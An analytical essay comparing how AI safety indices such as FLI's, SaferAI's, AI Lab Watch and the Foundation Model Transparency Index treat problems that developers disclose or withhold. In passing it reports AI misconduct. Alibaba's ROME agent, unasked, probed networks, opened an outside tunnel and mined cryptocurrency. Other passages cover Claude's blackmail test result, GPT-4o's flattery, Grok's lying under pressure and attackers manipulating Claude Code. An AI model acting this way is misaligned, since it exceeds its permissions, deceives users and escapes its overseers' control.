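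The penalty for nondisclosure depends on how much a company leaves out, and it is severe for companies that leave out everything. In its sheet on dangerous capability evaluations, FLI wrote "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral in all five areas of risk. FLI reserves an F for companies with no credible assessment, and it gave all three an F for Risk Assessment.

A company that leaves out one subject may face a much smaller penalty. FLI found no manipulation tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain. Reviewers could see that gap because the sheet has a row for manipulation. But if a developer publishes several deception tests and leaves out the worst result, its cell looks full and reviewers have no reason to suspect an omission. The deduction for silence, s, is therefore large for a company that publishes no safety tests and may be zero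 for one that withholds a single finding.

In FLI's survey, Z.ai said that it had not commissioned any outside safety testing before releasing its model. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, FLI noted only that there was no public mention of such testing. All four got an F for Risk Assessment, although only Z.ai had admitted a fault in its practice. Z.ai could still gain credit under Information Sharing, where completing the survey is one of ten indicators. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on that indicator adds 0.067 to the overall score.

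In a few parts of the index, a company may benefit from disclosing nothing. If it doesn't say whether outsiders can download or fine-tune its frontier model, FLI assumes they can't. This counts in the company's favor, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The assumption is reasonable for downloads, since people would notice if a company released a frontier model's weights. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported there. All three still failed the Governance & Accountability domain, so any benefit was small.

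Companies lose no marks on a subject about which they are all silent, because FLI chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. For example, the index has no indicator for how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A developer that admitted to poor security would give reviewers something to criticize, while the index would not show that its competitors had disclosed nothing.

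Reviewers may also have reason to treat the same missing information differently for different companies. FLI gives them a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain and suggests that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because their government expects different things of them. It lets reviewers decide how much allowance to make for this.

### Does the index suit Mistral?

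Mistral finished last with 0.33. One indicator does, to some extent, penalize developers that release their models' weights, as Mistral does. It assesses whether companies prevent users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which a developer can hardly do if anyone can download its best model. Another indicator, on user privacy, favors models that customers can run on their own machines. Both are in Current Harms, so they partly offset each other.

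The fine-tuning indicator also counts for too little to explain Mistral's last place. With equal weighting, raising Mistral from an F to an A on it would add 0.074 to its score, bringing it to about 0.40, which is still below DeepSeek's 0.47. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of their frontier models, and Z.ai came fifth.

Low benchmark scores are harder to attribute to open weights, because benchmarks test how a model behaves regardless of how the company distributes it. FLI had no results for Meta's model, and Mistral's came last among the other eight on all four benchmark collections. Its last place on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, is doubtful. Mistral averaged 0.67 out of 1 because it scored only 0.14 on a test of social discrimination. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 is only possible if that zero was left out.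 If this test were left out for every company, Mistral would average about 0.81 and finish ahead of Z.ai at 0.77.

The other results are clearer. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests they should refuse, Mistral scored 0.40 and the next-lowest model scored 0.77. Z.ai also releases its weights and had the highest score, 0.94, which weakens any argument by Mistral that its customers should decide what a model refuses. That argument also wouldn't explain why Mistral's model had the worst score for lying under pressure.

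Mistral lost further marks for not publishing documents that any developer could publish, including one that releases its models' weights. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, it signed voluntary commitments that included publishing a safety framework. FLI found no such framework two years later and gave Mistral an F for Safety Frameworks.

A stronger objection would be that FLI holds Mistral to standards meant for more capable models. FLI mainly selects frontier companies, but it also includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European company in the index. If Mistral's models are too weak to help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, it may have less need for the elaborate tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run. The grading scales don't explicitly account for this. But Mistral could have published evidence that its models are too weak to help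 with such attacks, or made the case in FLI's survey, which it didn't return.

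## How the FLI reviewers treated problems that developers disclosed

FLI publishes only some of its reviewers' remarks, so a reviewer may have lowered a grade because of a problem that no published remark mentions. But outsiders can compare the remarks in the July 2026 edition with the evidence on the grading sheets. That edition does not cover incidents that became public after its June 3 cutoff.

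### Alibaba's agent

While Alibaba's researchers were training ROME, an AI agent with 30 billion parameters, it probed the company's internal networks, opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. The company's firewall detected the activity before the researchers did. They described the episode in a paper on their training system, so it is a disclosed problem in the strict sense.

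FLI's incident record for Alibaba had only one entry, the problem that the company itself had disclosed. Reviewers referred to "agentic behaviors without permission", but they credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it" and praised its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity". Alibaba received a C- for Current Harms, the same grade as Z.ai. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher.

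So at least one reviewer gave credit for disclosure in the same domain where the incident could lower the grade. It is harder to tell which effect was larger. Alibaba's model beat Google's on three of the four sets of outside benchmarks, and the two were about level on the fourth, counting only the tests both took. Yet Google received a C, one step higher than Alibaba, despite several lawsuits over users' deaths. The agent incident may be why Alibaba's grade was lower, but Alibaba also gives users no way to keep their content out of its training data, and it faces American allegations, which it denies, that it helps the Chinese military.

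Despite the disclosure, Alibaba received an F in Risk Assessment, which covers tests of flagship models. A developer that reports a fault in a research model can therefore lose marks for the incident without gaining any for testing.

FLI also seems to have printed another company's survey answer in Alibaba's entry. Below the description of the agent is an answer to question 32 of FLI's company survey, which Alibaba didn't return. The answer describes an emergency drill in the past year, a round-the-clock duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. It probably belongs to Z.ai, which did return the survey and whose entry comes immediately before Alibaba's. FLI elsewhere credits Z.ai with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

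Apart from this answer, Alibaba's entry lists only one thing the company did after the firewall caught the agent, which was to publish the paper. Reviewers who thought Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident may have relied on another company's answer or read the paper itself.

### OpenAI's answers about outside testing

A company may let its own staff use a model for weeks before releasing it. A model inclined to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere could do so during that time, so it matters whether outside testers finish before internal use becomes widespread. OpenAI disclosed that the outside testers finished afterwards.

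FLI wrote that this left the period of internal use "largely unassessed". One of its four recommendations to OpenAI was to evaluate the risks before broad internal use. The grading sheet lists the timing for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as "not specified", and FLI did not make that recommendation to either company.

FLI also called OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. That conflicts with FLI's own grading sheet, which records that Meta's outside tests were finished before broad internal use. Meta had given the better answer, but FLI left it out of the published remarks.

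FLI treated disclosed payments to outside testers similarly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that they offer payment and that it doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI also named three testers with which it has no financial ties: the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and METR, a research nonprofit. In its summary, FLI said that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's payments limit testers' independence. Anthropic and Meta hadn't specified their financial ties to testers. FLI criticized unnamed "other companies" for saying too little about testers' independence.

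OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for Risk Assessment, and FLI put OpenAI first. OpenAI's answers therefore didn't lose it the lead, though they may have kept it from getting a B-. The grades give companies less reason to leave awkward questions blank than the reviewers' remarks might.

OpenAI's survey answers also mentioned a fault in a model, and this one does not seem to have counted against the company. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. FLI listed the withdrawal under OpenAI's incident response, as a successful use of the company's ability to withdraw a model, and did not list the flattery as an incident.

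### Grok's deception results

In its summary of the Risk Assessment grades, FLI referred to "a regressing Grok 4 model with concerning propensities". The phrase "concerning propensities" comes from xAI's own risk framework, where it is a category that covers deception and manipulation.

FLI's finding that the new model was worse for both deception and manipulation almost certainly came from xAI too. FLI's grading sheet cites the company's model card for Grok 4.1, which gives results for MASK, the test of lying under pressure, and for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. FLI refers to Grok 4 in its summary, while the card covers Grok 4.1, but the sheet contains no other source for such a decline.

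Two other developers had reported that their models were getting worse in some respect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 called the model "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessors, with no evidence of severe problems. Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.7 as very low, but higher than for its models before Claude Mythos Preview. In the published remarks, no reviewer criticized either company for this, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment.

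The reviewers may have treated the two companies differently because of the other evidence they had about each. OpenAI ran several kinds of tests, scored the severity of what it found and had Apollo Research look for scheming. FLI's sheet lists two tests for xAI, some comparisons with other models and no threshold at which the company would act. A reviewer could reasonably worry more about a developer that reports a decline without saying what it will do about it. Even so, xAI could have avoided that particular remark by leaving the results out.

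xAI couldn't have entirely hidden its models' tendency to lie, because the Center for AI Safety ran MASK on a later model, Grok 4.3. It scored 48.3, where lower is better, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, with 53.8. However, FLI lists no MASK result from Google's documents and doesn't mention Gemini's tendency to lie in its summary of the Risk Assessment grades. Reviewers had both outside scores, but on the sheet for a different domain.

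xAI received a D- for Risk Assessment. Reviewers also criticized its weak efforts to draw out the model's full capabilities and the absence of any tests of whether the model could do AI research. The four companies that had published little or nothing about such tests each received an F. Publishing a thin model card therefore seems to have been better for xAI than publishing none, although it might have done better still with a card that omitted the deception results.

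### Reports of misuse

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, into trying to break into about thirty targets, and that a few attempts had succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and published a report.

FLI included the attack in Anthropic's incident record. It noted that people had praised the company's transparency, and that critics had wanted more technical detail to check the claims. The published remarks contain no criticism of Anthropic for the attack, and the company received a B- for Current Harms, the highest grade in that domain. FLI's "progress highlights" for OpenAI include the company's regular reports on malicious uses it has stopped.

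Developers may find it easier to earn credit for reporting an attack than for reporting that their own model lied, because they are at fault only for the lying. They can also describe how they caught the attacker.

### Faults that reviewers criticized in silent companies too

Reviewers didn't always treat companies more leniently for staying silent about a problem. Anthropic's system card shows that the company ran no human uplift trial on Claude Opus 4.7. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI system's help than without it. FLI found no mention of trials on the other eight companies' flagship models, and it criticized all nine companies together.

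The FLI reviewers objected that OpenAI's published framework allows its leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on risks. They also objected that Google DeepMind and xAI hadn't made clear who decides whether to stop a release. OpenAI received a C+ for Safety Frameworks, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D.

Anthropic drew criticism for weakening its commitment to pause development. Its earlier framework committed it to pause on its own under certain conditions, while the new version commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". More secretive companies avoid this kind of criticism because they haven't published commitments that they could be accused of breaking. But Anthropic's B- was the highest grade for Safety Frameworks, and DeepSeek and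 Mistral, which had no framework, both received an F.

Asking every company the same question makes gaps easier to see, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. FLI's sheet showed which companies hadn't specified when outside testing took place or whether they paid for it, but most of the published criticism on these points was of companies that had answered.

### Criticism that came from the press

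FLI's sheets list 16 incidents, counting the related lawsuits over Character.AI, a chatbot company with ties to Google, as one. Only three clearly became public because the developer announced them: the attack that Anthropic reported, the incident with Alibaba's agent, and a cyberattack that led DeepSeek to limit new registrations. Journalists, courts, prosecutors, regulators and outside researchers made most of the others public.

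Reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The Washington Post first reported the link (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used Claude.

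OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral also seek defense work, but FLI says reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. The company's public dispute with the Pentagon may have drawn their attention. Reviewers also praised the limits Anthropic had set on domestic surveillance. The criticism shows that prominence can hurt a company, but it is little evidence of whether candor does, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed the alleged use.

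The news coverage had a similar emphasis. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV, repeated the military criticism but didn't mention Alibaba's agent, the timing of OpenAI's tests or Grok's deception results. Krishan put the school strike in his headline. A developer worried about headlines would have learned little from this coverage about how the index treats problems that developers disclose.

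OpenAI's lawsuits mostly belong in the same category. A partial exception is the case, cited by reviewers, of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards over time, and they cite as evidence its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. FLI calls the Model Spec an internal document, but OpenAI publishes it, and FLI has an indicator in Information Sharing that rewards companies for publishing such specifications. A company can therefore gain marks for publishing a document and later lose marks over a lawsuit that the document helped support.

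The closest case to a test of the concealment penalty is OpenAI's handling of warning signs before a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but allegedly rejected the recommendation, and apologized after the attack. FLI's sheet describes these events, but the published remarks on OpenAI's C for Current Harms don't mention them, so it is unclear whether any reviewer deducted extra marks because the company had known and said nothing.

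### Companies with no whistleblowing record

A company with no known whistleblowing complaints may treat its staff well, or its staff may have no safe way to complain. Reviewers were therefore split over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no published policy and no reported cases. FLI concluded that a lack of reported cases doesn't show that a company is accountable, though it usually isn't proof of a failure either.

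Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. They criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to speak badly of the company. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and OpenAI's alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister.

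In Governance & Accountability, OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba received a D- despite documented retaliation against a whistleblower over a sexual assault. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had fewer known whistleblowing cases than these four companies, but all received an F. Ranking companies by their number of known cases would have put those three ahead and introduced surveillance bias, because companies with working complaint channels and outspoken staff tend to have more cases on record. The domain also covers company structure, so the grades don't isolate the effect of whistleblowing records.

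OpenAI's and Meta's survey answers also show why reviewers may find more faults in a public policy than in a private one. OpenAI linked to its full policy. It didn't select misleading communications about what its AI can do from a list of concerns that a policy might explicitly cover, or former employees from a list of people protected against retaliation. Meta selected every item on both lists, but it publishes only a summary of its policy. Anybody can check OpenAI's answers against its policy, but reviewers had to take Meta's largely on trust. FLI nevertheless called the scores for the quality of Meta's policy "reasonable".

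### What the scores over four editions show

Anthropic has appeared in all four editions of the index and DeepSeek in three:

| Company | December 2024 | Mid-2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Anthropic's score rose by 0.51 between the first two editions. In that period it published the Claude Opus 4 system card, which included the blackmail test, so disclosing a serious problem didn't prevent a better score. The rise doesn't show that the disclosure helped, because Anthropic may have improved in other ways and FLI changed its indicators between editions.

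A steady score can also hide changes that offset each other. Anthropic's score changed by 0.01 between December 2025 and July 2026, a period in which the company weakened its promise to pause, FLI began to grade incident records, and reviewers criticized the company's military work. Anthropic may have lost marks for some of these developments and regained them elsewhere.

The more open companies are at the top of the overall ranking, but this does not by itself show how reviewers treated disclosed problems. The last column below gives each company's July 2026 average without the Information Sharing domain. These averages are slightly too low because they are calculated from the published letter grades.

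| Company | December 2025 grade | July 2026 grade | July 2026 score | Average without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 1.8 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | 0.1 |
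| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | 0.0 |

The top four companies stay in the same order without the domain that most directly rewards openness, so that domain alone doesn't explain their positions. Openness may still help them in other domains, but some evidence suggests that the leaders also do more safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest for Existential Safety because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic also had the best average on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, which don't depend on what the company discloses.

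Changes in a company's score from one edition to the next don't isolate the effect of a disclosure either. In the earlier example with equal weights, an incident report that earned no credit lowered the score by 0.056. By comparison, DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 across editions. xAI's D in December 2025 implies a score of at least 1.0, so its score must have fallen by at least 0.35 by July. Between those editions, xAI stopped answering the survey, and its image generator produced sexualized pictures of real people, including children. FLI also added two indicators and a new reviewer, and it graded newer models.

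Letter grades are even less suitable for tracking a small effect. FLI printed OpenAI's July grade as both a C and a C+, so the same score could count as a fall from the previous edition or as no change.

Suppose companies' scores change between editions for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.25. To detect an effect of 0.056 at the usual level of confidence, a researcher would need, by a rough calculation, about 160 score changes from companies that had disclosed an incident and 160 from companies that hadn't. With nine companies and two editions a year, collecting that much data would take about 18 years.

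## Checklist ratings: AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

FLI's reviewers use their own judgment, so outsiders can only estimate how much weight they give a disclosure. Checklist raters decide in advance what a developer should do or publish, assign points to each item and add them up. Anyone can then look up how many points a developer gets for disclosing something or for staying silent, and whether an unfavorable fact can lower its score.

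### One point for an answer, whatever the answer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the simplest rules of the three. A developer gets one point or none on each of 100 indicators. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index team to score. The team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussing the rest.

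Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists each answer for o3, OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025, with the score and the reason for it. Indicator 56 covers what the developer does to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI cited a blog post about secure infrastructure. The scorers gave OpenAI the point because the post described measures against theft, and they didn't have to decide whether those measures would stop a determined thief.

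Under the scoring notes for this indicator, a developer also gets the point if it discloses "that none are implemented". Companies with excellent security and companies with no security can therefore both score 1 if they disclose it, while a company that says nothing scores 0. In the terms used earlier, the credit for disclosure (t) is one point and the deduction for the problem (h) is zero, so disclosing the problem scores higher than staying silent, even if nobody else could ever expose it.

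Test results are scored the same way. A developer earns the point for indicator 48 if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results. The sample answer in the notes gives a 12% success rate for attempts to get help designing biological weapons, and a developer that reported 90% would earn the same point.

One of OpenAI's answers shows that a developer can disclose an unfavorable fact without losing a point. The company disclosed that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults in its products, doesn't cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or hallucinations. A critic might well object that a bounty for AI should cover the faults most specific to AI. OpenAI still got the point because it had stated what the program covers, what it leaves out and how much it pays.

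### Disclosures that earn nothing

These rules reward developers for being open about a subject, but much less for disclosing a particular bad result. To earn the point for risk testing, a developer only needs to publish results for a majority of the risks it says it considered. If it lists five risks and tests for all of them, it can leave out the two worst results and still earn the point. The developer also writes the list, and scorers would have trouble discovering that it had left off a risk such as deception.

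Anthropic earned this point for Claude 4, and probably would have earned it without reporting the blackmail test, which is a small part of its system card. If so, the index would give the same score to two developers that both publish many other test results, even if one disclosed the blackmail and the other concealed it.

A developer can score lower for an incomplete answer than for admitting it did nothing. Indicator 50 covers outside testing before release. OpenAI named five groups that had tested o3 or earlier versions of it, including the American and British government institutes and METR, but it got no point because it hadn't disclosed the terms of the testing or any payments. According to Stanford CRFM, a developer does earn the point if it discloses that no outsider tested its model.

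Not every admission earns a point. OpenAI acknowledged that it doesn't publish a summary of user feedback, and it got no point for that indicator because the notes require one.

Two indicators cover whether a developer discloses incidents, one for security breaches and one for misuse. Under the scoring notes, though, a developer earns each point by having a policy that explains how to report an incident, how quickly the company will respond, and when and whether it will publish the outcome. The company doesn't have to make every incident public. OpenAI earned the point for security breaches. It gave no answer on misuse and scored 0, although FLI later praised its regular reports on malicious uses of its models. A developer that published a frank account of an incident but had no reporting policy would earn neither point.

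The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers a reason to publish risk tests, but not a strong one. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested risks before release and published the results on release. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. An extra point out of 100 on the index is unlikely to outweigh those incentives.

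They also found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies may want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. If so, a company with a respectable score may not care much about gaining one more point.

Declining to write a report for the team doesn't always lower a company's score much either. Anthropic wrote one for the 2024 edition but not for 2025, and its score fell by 5 points. Mistral did the same, and its score fell by 37. OpenAI wrote one both times, and its score fell by 14. The comparison is rough because the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged between the two editions.

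### SaferAI's marks for promises

SaferAI uses a finer scale. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's safety framework on 65 criteria, choosing from seven levels between 0% and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its approach is exemplary. The criteria have different weights, but SaferAI groups them into four dimensions (identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk) that count equally.

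Because SaferAI now reads only the frameworks, a blackmail result in a system card can neither raise nor lower a company's score. This wasn't always so. For its first rating, in 2024, SaferAI also considered system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change:

- A framework commits a company to continuing a practice, while a system card may describe something it did once.
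- Larger companies publish more, so counting everything could favor them.
- System cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments fairly. The change also means that candid developers can't lose points for what they disclose in their cards, but they no longer earn credit for those cards either.

The same applies to incident disclosure. SaferAI counts external transparency as part of governing risk, so a developer could earn marks by promising in its framework to report incidents, but not by reporting one unless it also rewrote the framework.

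Admitting to a gap within a framework earns very little credit. Cohere says its framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk of models acting autonomously and copying themselves, because research on whether these could lead to real harm is still immature. Cohere scored 10% or less on SaferAI's criterion for whether companies justify leaving out certain risks. The scorers may have found its argument weak, but a company that left out the same risks without saying so could hardly have scored lower.

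SaferAI also scores tentative wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will", because outsiders can more easily hold a company to a firm commitment. A company that admits it is unsure whether it would pause development may therefore score lower than one that promises to pause and later breaks its word. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company breaking a promise. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

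A draft of xAI's framework specified capability thresholds at which the company would consider its models dangerous. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Under SaferAI's rules, removing the thresholds should lower xAI's score for specific commitments, but exceeding them wouldn't have affected it.

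A framework can also be easier to improve than a company's practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision on each criterion from the twelve companies' frameworks. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, and advising companies is a sensible way to get better frameworks. But the score alone doesn't show whether G42's practices improved along with its framework.

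### AI Lab Watch's marks for actions

Zach Stein-Perlman tried to score what companies do. On AI Lab Watch, he listed actions that companies could take to prevent catastrophes and sorted them into seven categories. He weighted these by their importance for safety and by how much the available evidence could reveal. These were the scores on July 13, 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
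|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
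| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

The scores had changed only slightly when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site that September. For instance, he had raised OpenAI's score for misuse prevention from 5% to 9%, which would add about half a point to its total. Stelling and colleagues, whose paper came out in December, give Google DeepMind's total as 20%.

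The risk assessment category covers whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, run experiments on how much the models help people with dangerous tasks, and prepare to check how models will act when the stakes are high. By that description, a company earns marks for testing and doesn't lose any for an alarming result. None of the seven categories grades the model's behavior itself, so there was no separate deduction for the blackmail result. Stein-Perlman covered what he called companies' "integrity incidents" in a separate article.

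Companies earn credit for disclosure mainly under risk information sharing, where Stein-Perlman wanted them to share information about incidents, risks and capabilities. This category is worth only 8 points out of 100. A system card that raised a company's score in it by ten percentage points would add 0.8 points to the company's total, while the same rise in risk assessment would add 2.7. A developer that publishes a bad result from a well-designed test might therefore gain more for running the test than for disclosing the result.

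Even this small category can matter for a company that scores little elsewhere. xAI scored 28% for sharing information, more than twice Google DeepMind's 13%, and this made up about three quarters of xAI's total. Companies that disclosed little received almost no credit. DeepSeek, for example, scored 0% in five of the seven categories.

### How much do the numbers depend on the weights?

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the weights and many of the scores were largely judgment calls. One commenter asked what a score of 37% meant and called it silly to score guesswork. Replying to another commenter, Stein-Perlman argued that the numbers contained a lot of real information that a more cautious design would leave out.

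The published scores support him on the ranking. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Meta and xAI would tie at 4%, and Microsoft and DeepSeek would remain last. The order of the leading companies doesn't depend on small differences between the weights.

The order of second and third place depends on how much weight the scorecard gives to sharing risk information. OpenAI did much better than Google DeepMind in that category but worse overall. OpenAI would catch up if the category's weight rose from 8% to about 23% and the other weights shrank in proportion. Someone who wanted the scorecard to reward disclosure more strongly could reasonably choose such a weight.

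A score of 37% on AI Lab Watch means that a company earned 37% of the marks available for the actions on Stein-Perlman's list, according to his own judgment of public evidence. It doesn't mean that the company is 37% safe or has reduced the danger by 37%. No company scored above 8% for preventing scheming or preparing for extreme security, categories that together make up a third of the total marks.

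### Why published tests attract criticism

In May 2025, AI Lab Watch announced a companion site, *AI Safety Claims Analysis*, which examined companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman believed it was almost the only analysis of its kind. He also wrote an article titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

A critic can show that a report doesn't support its claim only if the developer has published both. Suppose one developer says that its model can't give much help with making a biological weapon, but publishes test results in which the model answers difficult laboratory questions better than most experts. A critic can point out that the results don't support the conclusion. If a second developer publishes only the conclusion, the critic can complain about the lack of evidence but has no results to find flaws in. If a third developer publishes nothing,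 the critic has neither a claim nor evidence to analyze.

In July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored between 29% and 44% for risk assessment, while the other four companies scored 0% or 1%. The three companies that did the most testing therefore also gave critics the most material to criticize. A reader who counted the criticisms of each company could easily conclude that these three had the worst tests. This would be a form of surveillance bias, because critics focus on the companies that publish evidence.

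Stein-Perlman's scorecard corrects for this, because companies that publish no tests score close to zero on it. The criticism is useful, since a published test can be badly designed and developers can learn from having the flaws explained. But readers, or other raters, may see the criticism without the scorecard. A journalist could quote the title of Stein-Perlman's article in a story about Anthropic, but it wouldn't fit a story about DeepSeek, which had no report to criticize.

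### When a zero may be wrong

In 2023 and 2024, companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to protect their models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence from before the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

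The companies did far worse on weight security, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Three indicators covered this commitment: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. That average works out to eight of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those eight points between them.

Wang and colleagues explain that a zero means their search found no company document showing that the company had kept the promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well and still score zero. Wang and colleagues also question whether the commitment suited companies that hardly develop models.

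Readers can't infer poor security from a zero, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, only five of the 16 companies protect their weights well, and all five publish the details. In the second, ten companies protect their weights well, but only five of them publish the details. In both cases five companies score and 11 get a zero, but in the second, five of those 11 have good security.

Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought it fairer to use only what companies had deliberately published, because "companies themselves control their scores" that way. So problems exposed by outsiders can't lower a company's score. If a newspaper had revealed that one of the 11 companies kept its weights on an unprotected server, that company's score would have stayed at zero.

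The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some evidence of how often zeros are wrong. Its team sent each company its initial scores and invited corrections. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The final average was 40.69, so about a quarter of the points came from this stage. Most of the changes followed from what the companies said, though a few came from the team making its scoring more consistent. A rater who doesn't ask companies for corrections will probably record many zeros for practices they would willingly describe.

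Raters also overlook information that companies have published. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the index's team used an AI agent alongside its human researchers. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for eight. Some of what the agent found was irrelevant, so people still had to check it.

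A zero can at least prompt a company to publish what it does. Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, and they credit the index with some of these disclosures. The index and the White House study covered different sets of companies and used different tests, so their totals aren't directly comparable. IBM scored zero for weight security in the White House study but earned the point in the index, while Meta scored zero in both.

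Wan and colleagues argue that a developer can describe its security well enough to earn the point with little or no loss of security, although some companies might say that a description would help thieves. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn the point, even though they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. If a description adds so little risk, a rater can fairly give a company a zero for not providing one, as long as readers understand that the zero is for the missing description.

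### Companies that escape the zero

Giving a zero for nondisclosure penalizes it only if the rater scores the companies that disclose nothing. Six companies, including Mistral and Inflection AI, promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks but didn't. SaferAI rated only companies with a framework, so it gave these six no score, although FLI did rate Mistral. Cohere kept its promise and came last in SaferAI's ranking with 8%. Mistral would have scored 0% on every criterion, but someone who reads only that ranking sees Cohere at the bottom and no mention of Mistral.

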